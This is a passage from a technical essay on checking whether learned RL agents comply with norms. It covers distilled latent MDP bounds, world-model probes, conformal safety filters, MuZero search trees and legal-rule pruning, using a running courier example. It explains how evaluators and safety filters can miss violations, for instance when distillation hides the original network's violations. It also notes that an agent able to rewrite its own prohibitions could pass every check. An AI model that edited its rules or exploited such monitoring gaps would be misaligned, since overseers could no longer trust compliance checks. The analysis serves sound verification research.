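The distance cannot exceed 1, so bounds of 15 to 68 guarantee nothing. The label-only bound is also far above 1 in every task. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a transition loss of about 0.0001, less than a thousandth of the best result in the table. The 2021 paper reports transition losses of mostly 0.2 to 0.6 and describes them as upper limits on the average distance, but this omits the factor γ/(1 − γ) that appears in its theorem.

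The models may be much better than the bounds suggest, because the reported loss overestimates the true loss. Measuring the true loss would require many samples of what follows each state and action, so the program instead averages 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the next code that occurred. With about 33,400 steps, this average is within 0.01 of its expected value with 99.5 per cent confidence.

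However, the average stays above zero even for a perfect model if the next code is uncertain. A perfect model of the short route would score 0.1 on nine trips out of ten and 0.9 on the tenth, which averages 0.18 even though the model's real error is zero. More data would not reduce this average. The same problem arises in the control tasks, even where their physics is deterministic, because states that share a code can lead to different codes.

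Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward of the distilled policy in the environment with its value in the model, and the results were more encouraging. The gap was 0.04 for LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks. If rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as the theory assumes, discounted totals can range from −50 to 50, so these gaps are fairly small. But a model can predict total reward well and still inaccurately estimate how often the policy breaks a norm, especially if breaking it doesn't reduce the reward.

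The failure probabilities also cannot be compared directly with a PCTL bound such as P≤0.05, because they are discounted. In MountainCar and Acrobot, failure means that the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal. If an episode lasted 200 steps, certain failure would score only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13, and a discounted score of 0.05 would correspond to an undiscounted failure probability of 0.37.

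### Which policy the guarantee covers

Delgrange and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for the distilled policy. They measure the losses on the states and actions that occur when this policy acts in the real environment. Low losses on the training data are not enough, because that data comes from the original policy.

The distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals, and sometimes more. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that distillation can remove erratic behaviour, since the distilled policy treats all states with the same code alike. This is useful for control, but it can hide the original network's violations from an evaluator. For example, the courier's network might take the long route except when a van is parked by the depot gate. If the codes ignore the van, the distilled policy may always take the long route and pass a 0.05 bound that the original breaks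 whenever the van is there.

The guarantee would apply to the deployed system if its operator replaced the original network with the distilled policy. Otherwise, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the two make the same choices in the situations that matter for the norm.

Even for the distilled policy, the bound applies to the average distance, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. If the courier spends one step in five at the depot, the distance there can be up to five times the average. A norm about a whole delivery depends on the distance at the depot, where the delivery starts, and the guarantee for that state weakens as deliveries take more steps.

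### Untaken actions

The latent MDP can appear to support claims about avoidability even for actions that training did not cover, because it contains a prediction for every latent action in every latent state. If the distilled courier always takes the short route, for example, the long route contributes nothing to the losses. As with a hand-written model, an error about the long route would go unnoticed and could make an avoidable risk look unavoidable.

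It helps only a little if the courier occasionally takes the long route. The model's error for a particular state and action can be as large as the total loss divided by the fraction of steps on which that pair occurs. If the courier is at the depot for one step in five and takes the long route on one delivery in 100, the pair makes up 0.2 per cent of all steps. The model could then have a total loss of 0.002 and still predict the result of taking the long route completely wrongly.

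When actions are continuous, the latent model omits some alternatives. LunarLander's engines accept any pair of settings between −1 and 1, but the latent MDP in the 2023 paper has only three actions per state. The encoder learns these three from the original policy's behaviour. If the policy never tried the manoeuvre that would have avoided a crash, the latent model may not contain it.

The distilled policy may reach states that the original rarely visits, so Delgrange and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to widen the training data. The original policy can be trained from random starting states, or the distilled policy can choose some of the actions during data collection, for example half of them at first. Both methods can improve the model's predictions, but the final guarantee still covers only the behaviour of the policy used to measure the losses.

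An evaluator can obtain a guarantee for an alternative by running it. The theorem holds for any policy that acts on the codes, so the evaluator can measure the losses of a second courier that always takes the long route and derive a separate bound for it. If both bounds were tight enough, they would show that the short route carried avoidable risk. The second courier would have to take the long route many times, in a simulator or on the road. The either-or goals of Richens and colleagues make those trips unnecessary, but only for agents that accept goals and pursue them competently.

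Ruling out every safer alternative would require accurate predictions for all the untaken actions. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. In his example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor has a model that predicts a rarely used shortcut is safe, although forklifts it has never encountered drive there. He proposes updating the error estimates as the robot collects data and marking such routes as uncertified until there is enough evidence. This is a research agenda and has not been tested experimentally, but the "uncertified" mark would at least prevent a model checker from relying on unsupported predictions about untaken actions.

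## Learned world models and the facts that norms mention

The tables and latent MDPs extracted from networks have a finite list of states, which a model checker can go through one by one. Most learned world models have no such list. They represent each situation as a vector of numbers and predict the next vector, so an evaluator can try any action from any recorded situation. How useful these predictions are for judging a norm depends on which facts the vector retains.

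### Asking about an untaken action

A latent world model has two main parts, which Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, write as

z = E(o) and z′ ~ f(z, a).

The encoder E turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a latent state z. The dynamics model f predicts the next latent state from z and an action a. Suppose the courier took the short route, and an evaluator wants to know what the long route could have led to:

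1. Encode what the courier's camera recorded at the depot.
2. Give the model the action "long route" instead of the action the courier took.
3. Feed the predicted latent state back into the model with the next action, and repeat until the delivery ends.
4. Check each predicted latent state with a classifier trained on labelled examples of violations.

If the model samples its predictions, repeating the procedure produces several histories from the same choice cell. A deterministic model produces only one history for each sequence of actions. In both cases, the evaluator must already know which actions were available, because the model also returns predictions for unavailable actions, such as taking a closed road.

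World models differ in what they learn to predict. Dreamer learns latent states from which a decoder can reconstruct the observations. DINO-WM predicts the features that a pretrained image network, DINOv2, would compute from future images. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns to predict only the reward, the value of the state, and the distribution over actions that its search produced. Training runs the model for a few steps alongside a recorded episode and penalises errors in these three predictions at each step (He, Moerland and colleagues, *What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023).

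A reconstruction loss penalizes a model for omitting anything visible, but a sign at the edge of a protected area covers few pixels, so omitting it raises the loss only slightly. MuZero's objective penalizes omitting the sign only if the sign helps to predict reward, value or the search's choices.

### States that share a value

MuZero's training is based on value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to order k if it correctly predicts k steps of reward plus the discounted value of the state reached, for every policy in one chosen set and every value function in another. A model has "proper" value equivalence if it gives the correct long-run value for every policy in the policy set. If that set contains all deterministic policies, planning with the model can find an optimal policy.

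Even such a model can be useless for judging a norm. Suppose the courier earns 100 on delivery and loses nothing for entering the protected area. After the first step of the short route, it is either in the area or on an ordinary street. From either place, its only option is to drive on and deliver the parcel one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, both states are worth 90. A value-equivalent model can therefore give them the same latent state without any error in reward, value or policy.

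If a new bridge made the long route as quick as the short one, the states after the first step of either route would all be worth 90, and the model could merge them too. A classifier trained on equal numbers of trips by each route could at best assign this merged latent state a probability of (0.1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.06 of lying in the area. The evaluator would find the same risk on both routes and conclude that the courier had no safer option. If the classifier also received the courier's first action, it could distinguish the routes again, but it still could not tell a trip that entered the area from one that did not.

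Value equivalence does not force a model to merge these states, and a particular network may happen to keep them apart. A designer could also make the distinction matter by penalizing entry into the area, but this helps only with norms the designer thought of before training.

### Reading labels out of latent states

Probes can also test whether the latent state of a world model retains a fact. Kim and colleagues used them in a task in which a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax exceed 72°C. A linear probe on encoded colour images had an accuracy of 0.870, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases, was only 0.626, and guessing would score 0.5. With infrared images added, accuracy was 0.979 and balanced accuracy was 0.988.

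Ordinary accuracy is misleading because violations are rare, including when the model predicts 16 steps ahead. In that test about 10 per cent of the wax sequences were unsafe, so always answering "safe" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. The colour-image model was right 83 per cent of the time. It wrongly predicted overheating in 15 per cent of the sequences, including one in which the robot was lifting the pan away from the heat.

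These errors affected what the robot did. A safety filter built on the colour-image model failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter with infrared input lifted it every time. Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct infrared ones. A probe recovered no more information about overheating from its latent state than from that of the colour-image model, yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at more variable temperatures. The model had apparently learned that lifting is safer than waiting without learning to tell how hot the wax was. Such a model might support a claim that another action was less risky, but not a verdict on whether the wax overheated.

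A second task used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images showed a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. A full bottle and an empty one put the robot at different moments, because only the full one spills when tilted. The camera cannot distinguish these moments, so a model trained on its images has to treat a settled fact as chance. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-image model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor added, this happened only once.

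A better encoder cannot recover a fact that the observations lack. If the boundary of a protected area is only a line on a map, for example, the courier's model needs the boundary's position as an input. An encoder can also discard a fact that the observations contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a ball that a planner steers through a maze. The images show a block in the maze, but data on the ball's position and speed do not include it. An action is a hazard if the ball then hits the block or a wall.

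They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was a hazard in one and safe in the other. They also sorted similar latent states and actions into cells and measured the "overlap", the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. To accept no hazard in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions. The table compares three latent states, each with a trained classifier set to accept about 2 per cent of hazards.

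| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without labels | 0.96–0.97 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.018 | 0.153 |
| World model trained with labels too | 0.94–0.96 | 0.10 | 0.318 | 0.021 | 0.116 |
| Separate encoder trained only on labels | 0.44–0.46 | 0.86 | 0.161 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

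The scene pairs are the clearest evidence that the ordinary world model lost information about the block, because its filter gave the same answer to both scenes of every pair. The refusals are harder to interpret, because the same classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions even when it received the full state, including the block's position. Lost information therefore explains only a small part of the ordinary model's 30 per cent refusal rate.

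Adding the safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, although this result comes from one environment and a single training run. An evaluator who needs a particular fact may do better to train a separate encoder for it than to change the world model's training. But that encoder takes real observations as input, so to check an imagined future, the evaluator would also need a model that predicts the encoder's latent state several steps ahead.

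*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a constraint after training by giving an example of a failure. It then treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the example exceeds a calibrated threshold. This would suit norms that nobody anticipated, but if the model gives the protected area and the street the same latent state, any threshold that counts one as a failure also counts the other.

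### Actions that the training data seldom covers

Claims about avoidability depend on predictions about actions the agent did not take, and a model may have little data on these. He et al. tested MuZero agents in two control tasks, Cart Pole and a deterministic Lunar Lander, and in the video game Breakout. For every possible sequence of four or eight actions from each sampled state, they compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total. The model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to take. This trend seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

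They also searched the learned model without guidance from MuZero's policy. This worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in the other two environments. The same search did much better with the true model. The policy normally keeps the search close to actions the agent already favours, where the learned model is more accurate, but an evaluator looking for a better alternative has to search where the model is less accurate.

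These experiments measured errors in reward, in deterministic environments and with one kind of world model. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found a similar pattern in a model that follows the design of Dreamer 4 and learned from 427 hours of video with recorded actions. Its errors concentrated in situations and actions that were rare in the data. They describe three kinds of failure, each of which would mislead an evaluator in its own way:

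- The encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. In an unseen maze, for example, the walls may come out as those of a maze from the training data. The labels are then wrong before any prediction begins.
- The prediction barely depends on the action. The model then shows almost the same future for both of the courier's routes, so every violation looks unavoidable.
- The predicted scene drifts into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

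An evaluator can test whether a world model's predictions depend on actions by shuffling the actions in a batch of recorded data. If the prediction error hardly changes, the predictions depend little on the actions.

Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signs that need no labels. One is disagreement between predictions that start from the same situation and action but use different random seeds. In tests on about 9,000 held-out sequences, all three signs tracked the model's error. They could help mark a predicted alternative as unreliable, but disagreement between seeds is ambiguous when the outcome itself is uncertain. Even a perfect model of the short route would show such disagreement, because one in ten of its predictions should enter the protected area.

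Unreliable predictions can also be too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that filters trained on imagined futures underestimate danger in unfamiliar situations. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, describes generated videos in which a task succeeds although the real robot would have failed. If predictions about the long route were too optimistic, the evaluator might blame the courier for rejecting an alternative that was no safer.

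Models that predict sequences of text or moves may contain an implicit world model, which can be incoherent even when the models' usual output looks correct. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested models trained on the board game Othello by replacing some of their chosen moves with other legal ones. The model trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly after these detours, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert players avoid bad moves, so championship records contain few examples of what follows one.

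The same work tested models that write directions for taxi rides. Two routes that end at the same junction with the same destination should allow the same continuations. A model trained on random walks passed this test perfectly when it compared only the next step, but scored 50 per cent when it compared longer continuations. Checking only the next step can therefore miss that a model treats one state as two.

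*HalluWorld* (2026) applied a related idea to newer language models, comparing their answers with explicit reference worlds. It sorts their errors into those of perception, memory, causality and uncertainty, and reports that the frontier models it tested still made many of them.

### How prediction errors add up

Each predicted latent state becomes the input for the next prediction, so a small error can grow. He et al. found that MuZero's predictions were almost exact over short horizons but got steadily worse over five to ten steps, even for the agent's own behaviour.

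Suppose a model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most 1 per cent in every state, measured by total variation distance. Over 50 steps, the probability of any event can then be wrong by at most 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Test data usually support only a weaker claim, that the error at each step averages 1 per cent over all runs. Different runs may go wrong at different steps, so the limit becomes

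50 × 0.01 = 0.5.

If the model predicts a 0.02 risk of entering the protected area, the true risk could be as high as 0.52. Showing that the courier stays within the 0.05 bound requires a total error of at most 0.03, or an average of at most 0.0006 per step.

This is a worst case, since some errors cancel out and others do not affect the norm. Training can also reduce the growth in error. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of a two-jointed arm on its own multi-step predictions. A planner using this model reached the goal in 83.5 per cent of trials, compared with 24.5 per cent when the model was trained only on single steps.

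### What calibrated guarantees prove

Conformal calibration provides a guarantee without requiring an accurate model. A classifier scores how dangerous each proposed action is, and the filter refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. To choose τ, Mootz and colleagues collect n known hazards that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and take the score in position

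k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋.

The probability that the filter accepts a new hazard is then at most δ. In the maze, n was 598 and δ was 0.02, so τ was the 11th lowest score. The proof assumes that the new hazard and the calibration hazards are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are drawn independently from the same source. The bound holds for any classifier, but a poor one will usually refuse more safe actions.

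The guarantee limits the share of hazards that the filter accepts, but a large share of the accepted actions can still be hazards. If nine out of ten proposed actions were hazards, and the filter accepted 2 per cent of them and 70 per cent of the safe actions, about one accepted action in five would be a hazard. The guarantee also applies to each action separately. Over 50 actions, the 2 per cent limits add up to 100 per cent, which places no limit on the chance that the filter accepts at least one hazard.

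The limit also applies to all hazards together, so a filter can meet it overall while exceeding it for one kind of hazard. The maze filter that could not detect the block accepted 1.8 per cent of all hazards but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block. An evaluator concerned with one norm should therefore calibrate on violations of that norm. The method needs at least 49 such violations at δ = 0.02, and they may be too rare to supply that many.

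A filter can stay within its limit by refusing nearly everything. Kim and colleagues calibrated both their rice-pouring models to allow about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, each allowed 14 per cent of pours. With an empty bottle, the model with the touch sensor allowed 60 per cent and the colour-image model only 18 per cent. This caution prevents spills but distorts judgements about whether a spill was avoidable. If the evaluator treats every refused action as unsafe, a robot that spilled rice may seem to have had no safe alternative when it had several.

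Exchangeability is also hard to justify for a deployed agent. The maze calibration data came from random actions, which at least cover actions that a planner would reject. But the planner's own proposals come from a different distribution, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to those proposals for future work.

*Pixels to Proofs* addresses whole sequences of actions. Nath and colleagues calibrate a region around each predicted latent state that should contain the true one. To keep the total failure probability over T steps below δ, they allow each step a failure probability of δ/T. For a 95 per cent guarantee over 50 steps, this is 0.001 per step, which requires at least 999 calibration transitions. The planner keeps every region along the sequence inside the part of the latent space that a classifier marks as safe.

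Their theorem states that the true latent states stay in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ if prediction errors during use are exchangeable with those in calibration and the controller can correct every error of the permitted size. It does not show that the classifier marks the right latent states as safe, and the classifier is calibrated separately. In 35 trials per task, the method respected the constraint in 94 per cent of cube trials and in all arm and rope trials. Versions without the tubes did much worse on the cube and rope tasks.

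The evaluator can also calibrate the final judgement directly. Wan and colleagues describe methods that calculate a satisfaction margin, a number that is positive if a trajectory satisfies a temporal-logic formula and negative if it does not. Suppose the courier must stay at least 200 metres from the area and the model predicts that it will come no closer than 260, a margin of 60. If 95 per cent of past predictions were wrong by no more than 80 metres, the prediction does not establish compliance. The 80 metres already includes errors from every step, so the evaluator does not have to add them up, but this method requires past runs in which the courier took the route in question.

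None of these calibrations shows which states a model has merged. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with two coordinates and an encoder that keeps only the first. The second coordinate has no effect on the first, but it grows without limit unless it starts at zero, and safety falls as it grows. Two runs can therefore have identical latent states and actions forever while one stays safe and the other becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The latent model predicts both runs perfectly, and no monitor that reads only latent states and actions can distinguish them.

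If the hidden information can do only limited harm, a guarantee is still possible. With h as the true level of safety, and zero as the boundary, they prove that

h ≥ −(σ + D).

To guarantee actual safety, a designer has to build two margins into the filter, σ for errors in the latent model and D for states that the encoder merges. D is the largest "fiber defect", the most by which any reachable state can be less safe than the chosen reference state with the same latent state. The filter's own safety score must also not overstate the safety of any reference state. In tests with learned cartpole encoders, the fiber defect indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the model error did not. For a yes-or-no fact such as being in the protected area, one merged pair of states is enough to raise the defect to its maximum.

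### World models built for verification

Delgrange proposes "foundation world models" that would include the norm from the start. A formal specification would generate the reward, and a verifier would check the world model and policy throughout learning. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a program for a model checker such as PRISM. The verifier would check the program for faults, and the language model would revise it.

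A program of this kind would avoid several of the problems with latent states. It lists the available actions, separates choice from chance, and can give "in the protected area" its own variable, which no training objective can merge with anything else. But the verifier checks the program against the specification, not against the world, so it would miss a wrong probability for the long route, as it would in a hand-written model.

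Delgrange also suggests building on safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is certified as better under every model that fits the data. An evaluator could apply the same rule to blame, calling a violation avoidable only if every such model contains a compliant alternative. With little data on the long route, the route would be dangerous in at least one model that fits, so the evaluator would withhold judgement.

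Delgrange expects difficulties with inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as specifications drift. The last matters most for norms. In his warehouse example, a blocked corridor invalidates part of the specification, so the language model rewrites that part. This is sensible for a route plan, but an agent that could also rewrite its prohibitions might pass every check by changing the rules it is checked against. The norms would have to be kept where the language model cannot revise them.

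## Search trees grown in a learned model

An evaluator who queries a world model has to decide which actions to try. Some agents query the model themselves before every action and collect the results in a search tree. This tree is the closest thing to an explicit branching structure that a learned agent builds. The agent only needs to find one good action in it, so the tree can omit much of what a normative claim depends on.

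### One cycle of the search

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree through many short simulations. The root stands for the present situation. For every action at every node, the search keeps a visit count N, an average value Q and a prior P, which is the probability that the policy network gives the action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* divides each simulation into three stages:

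1. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches one it has not tried. The score is Q + c · P · √(ΣN) / (1 + N), where ΣN counts the visits to all actions at that node and c is about 1.25.
2. The world model predicts the reward and the latent state that follow the untried action. The search adds this state to the tree as a new node, and the network estimates the node's value and the priors of its actions.
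3. The search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new node, and uses the totals to update the average Q of every action on the path.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then samples an action with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root.

| Part of the search tree | Branching-time counterpart |
|---|---|
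| Root | present moment |
| Node | later moment |
| Action at a node | choice cell |
| Paths below an action | some of the histories in that cell |
| Average value Q | estimate of the action's quality |
| Prior P | policy's probability for the action |

Each node stands for one sequence of actions, so no node has two pasts.

Q can differ from the action quality used in Expected Act Utilitarianism, which assumes the agent will make the best possible choices later. Q averages over every continuation the search has tried, including poor ones. In the earlier example with h1 raised to 10, K1 led to a choice between K3, worth 10, and K4, worth 6.8. If the search has tried K3 once and K4 four times, K1 averages 7.44 and ranks below K2, which is worth 7.5. The error shrinks as the search concentrates on K3, but a short search may stop while K1 still ranks below K2.

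### Missing branches

The score steers the search towards actions that the policy already favours. Suppose the policy network gives the short route a prior of 0.9 and the long route 0.1, and the short route's value, on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1, stays at 0.8. An untried action starts with a value of 0. After 50 simulations on the short route, the short route's score is 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.9 × √50/51 = 0.96, and the long route's is 1.25 × 0.1 × √50 = 0.88. The search first tries the long route at the 59th simulation, so the usual Atari search of 50 simulations would not explore it.

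A search tree can be too small to include every action at the root. In the video game Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions. An evaluator could give all actions equal priors, but when He and colleagues did this in Cart Pole, the errors in predicted value along the simulated paths increased.

Every branch also ends in an estimated value. If the courier's tree stops one step before the protected area, the last node summarizes everything that may follow in a single number, from which we cannot tell whether the courier enters. The tree can show that a predicted path breaks a norm within the steps it covers, but not that the path complies afterwards.

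Even the list of available actions is uncertain below the root. MuZero gets the legal actions from the environment only at the root. Further down, it relies on the network to give illegal actions low priors. The search can also continue past the end of a game. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used the rules of the game at every node and had neither problem. An evaluator who finds a compliant path deep in MuZero's tree must therefore check that the agent could have taken it.

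Good play is weak evidence that the branches are accurate. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero that could also reconstruct observations from latent states. The model became less accurate over longer simulations, more so in Atari games than in board games, yet planning corrected enough of the errors for the agent to play well. Such reconstructions would help an evaluator label the nodes, but the evaluator needs every label to be right, which is more than the agent needs to make a good choice at the root.

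MuZero runs a new search at every step. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) describes a later version whose training records keep only the visit counts at the root and one overall value. To examine a past decision, an evaluator must have saved the tree at the time or must repeat the search with the same network. Repeating it with a newer network, as one version of MuZero does to improve its training data, produces a different tree.

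### Adding chance nodes

MuZero's model predicts one latent state for each action, so the courier's short route has a single successor that must represent both entering the protected area and driving safely. Its estimated value can still be right on average, but the 0.1 risk does not appear in the tree.

Values further down the search tree can be wrong even on average. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this problem to actions that depended on an outcome the model leaves out. Suppose fog covers the short route with probability 0.1, and the courier sees it only after setting out. In the training data, the courier pulled over in fog and drove on in clear weather. A model given only the actions will wrongly predict that "short route, then drive on" is guaranteed to be safe and worth 81. A courier that drove on in all weather would enter the area with probability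 0.1, and with a loss of 150 its plan would be worth 67.5.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which splits each transition into two steps. The agent's action leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved and before the next roll of the dice. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search picks actions by score, and chance nodes, where it samples outcomes from predicted probabilities. In branching-time terms, an afterstate represents a choice cell just after the agent has acted, and the chance outcomes divide the histories within it.

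The model learns the possible outcomes during training instead of being given a list. An encoder assigns each new observation one of 32 codes, and another network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. In Go, which has no chance, the model learned a single outcome. In backgammon it learned 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. This is good evidence that the model can separate choice from chance, at least in games. But a model could learn 21 outcomes without learning that a double has probability 1/36 and any other roll 1/18.

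Chance nodes help with rare outcomes because they list a probability for every code, including codes the search has not sampled. If the search tries the long route ten times, it has an 82 per cent chance of never sampling the outcome with probability 0.02. The evaluator can still find that outcome's probability at the chance node and run the model once more to see where it leads. But the codes do not identify the source of an outcome. If another driver forces the courier off the road, the courier's tree may record that driver's choice as chance.

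The extra branches also make the search shallower for the same number of simulations. Stochastic MuZero used 100 simulations per move in the puzzle game 2048 and 1,600 in backgammon. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, had already searched over actions and discrete codes for the environment's response. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a search with the same alternating nodes.

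### How much tree a comparison needs

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a sampled tree can be enough to choose well, however many states the environment has. Their algorithm needs a simulator that returns a reward and a random next state for any state and action. It draws C next states for each of the k actions at the root, does the same at each of those states, and continues to depth H. It gives the leaves a value of 0 and works back to the root:

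Q_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × average over the C samples s′ of max Q_{h−1}(s′,a′).

A tree with k actions, C samples of each action and depth H has (kC)^H leaves. With 4 actions, 10 samples of each and depth 5, this is 40⁵, or 102.4 million. A deterministic environment needs only one sample per action, which reduces the count to 4⁵, or 1,024. MuZero's standard setting for board games is 800 simulations per move, which add at most 800 nodes.

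The theorem guarantees that an agent that runs this algorithm at every step achieves a value within ε of the best possible from every state, provided that

λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4,

H = log_γ(λ/V_max), rounded up, and

C = (V_max²/λ²) × (2H · ln(kH · V_max²/λ²) + ln(R_max/λ)).

R_max is the largest reward and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). None of these formulas contains the number of states, but they still require very large trees. With R_max = 1, four actions, a discount factor of only 0.5 and an error of up to a tenth of V_max, the theorem requires depth 8 and about 5.7 million samples per action at every node. The tree with 102.4 million leaves is far smaller than this. At γ = 0.9, rewards after its fifth step could amount to 59 per cent of V_max, and the algorithm would leave them all out.

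Kearns and colleagues' proof works because a sample can estimate an average well even when it badly misrepresents the range of outcomes. The theorem therefore suits obligations based on expected value, provided that the estimates are accurate enough to separate the best action from the rest. The courier's two routes are worth 67.5 and 70.2, so the evaluator will rank them correctly if each estimate is off by less than 1.35. The theorem does not suit guarantees, which concern every history in a choice cell. If the evaluator samples each route ten times, there is a 28 per cent chance that neither set of samples includes an entry into the protected area.

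The same algorithm can estimate avoidable risk without an explicit MDP. The evaluator sets the reward to −1 for the first entry into the area and 0 otherwise, and removes the discount, which the theory allows when the number of steps is fixed. The best value at the root then estimates the lowest risk that any policy could achieve within those steps. With few samples this estimate is too optimistic, because the algorithm picks whichever action looked safest in those samples. If two routes each carry a risk of 0.1 and the evaluator samples each ten times, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.05, so half of an unavoidable risk would seem avoidable. Testing the chosen route on fresh samples removes this bias.

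Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to shrink the tree. The algorithm can take fewer samples at deeper levels, use estimated values at the leaves, as MuZero does, or merge identical states at the same level. Merging is safe for rewards, but it would erase a promise that the courier made on only one of the paths, unless the state records that promise.

No such method removes the exponential growth in general. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree in which a single randomly chosen leaf has a reward, so a planner has to search a large part of the tree to find it. The same applies if only one sequence of actions complies with a norm. With 20 successive choices between two actions, an evaluator may have to check about a million sequences before concluding that a violation was unavoidable. An explicit MDP makes the task easier. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability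 in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) uses tree search to compute maximum reachability probabilities in models too large for ordinary value iteration.

### Rules that prune a planning tree

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) applied legal rules to a tree while an agent was planning with it. A simulated robot arm had to push a 9-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell was off-limits, so the most direct path was illegal. Each agent did 400 runs, made up of 50 variations on each of eight pairs of start and goal.

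The planner grows a rapidly exploring random tree, which samples possible pushes instead of choosing them by visit counts. For each push, the world model DINO-WM predicts the next latent state, and a probe estimates the cube's position from that state. Branches are at most three pushes long. The arm carries out the first push of the best branch, and the planner then grows a new tree.

Waldner and colleagues wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, so exceptions can override prohibitions. A coloured sign controls access to the centre. When it turns yellow, the cube must first go to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green, which permits entry to the centre, unless the cube has already been there, in which case it turns red and stops the arm. If a cube is in the centre illegally, a fallback rule requires it to leave.

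They compared three kinds of agent and a benchmark:

- The "realistic" agent ignores the rules.
- The "social" agent removes every push that the probe predicts will end in an illegal position.
- The "deviant" agent keeps such pushes but adds a cost equal to half a cell's width, so it breaks a rule when the progress is worth more than that.
- The "oracle" follows the social agent's procedure with the simulator's true positions.

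The social agent kept the cube entirely out of illegal cells in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached the goal in 66.2 per cent of runs, while the other two nearly always did. The oracle complied in 93 per cent of runs, and Waldner and colleagues attribute the 28.3-point difference to errors in perception.

The mean error in the predicted position was 3.1 centimetres, or 23 per cent of a cell's width, and one prediction in 100 was wrong by at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell. These errors also triggered the fallback rule by mistake. In 68 of the 129 cases in which the social agent had to leave the centre, the cube was not there. When the planner treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side, which covers typical errors but not the largest ones, compliance rose to 88.7 per cent and the agent reached the goal more often.

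The agent responded to changes in the rules. When the cube was outside the centre, the social agent moved it into the centre on 7.4 per cent of decisions while the centre was forbidden and on 53.5 per cent while it was permitted. In a separate experiment of 400 runs, a new rule at the third step required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 runs, and in 114 of these it reached a legal cell by the next step. It eventually returned to the start in 329 of the 400 runs. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds.

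The rule "Stay out of the centre cell" has several reasonable readings. It can apply to the cube's midpoint or to any part of the cube, and to the whole path or only to the moments when the cube is at rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each reading, but only for this rule. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied.

| Agent | Midpoint, whole path | Any part, whole path | Midpoint, at rest | Any part, at rest |
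|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 13.8 | 11.3 | 35.2 | 13.0 |
| Social | 94.8 | 65.5 | 97.8 | 83.3 |
| Deviant | 55.7 | 44.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 |

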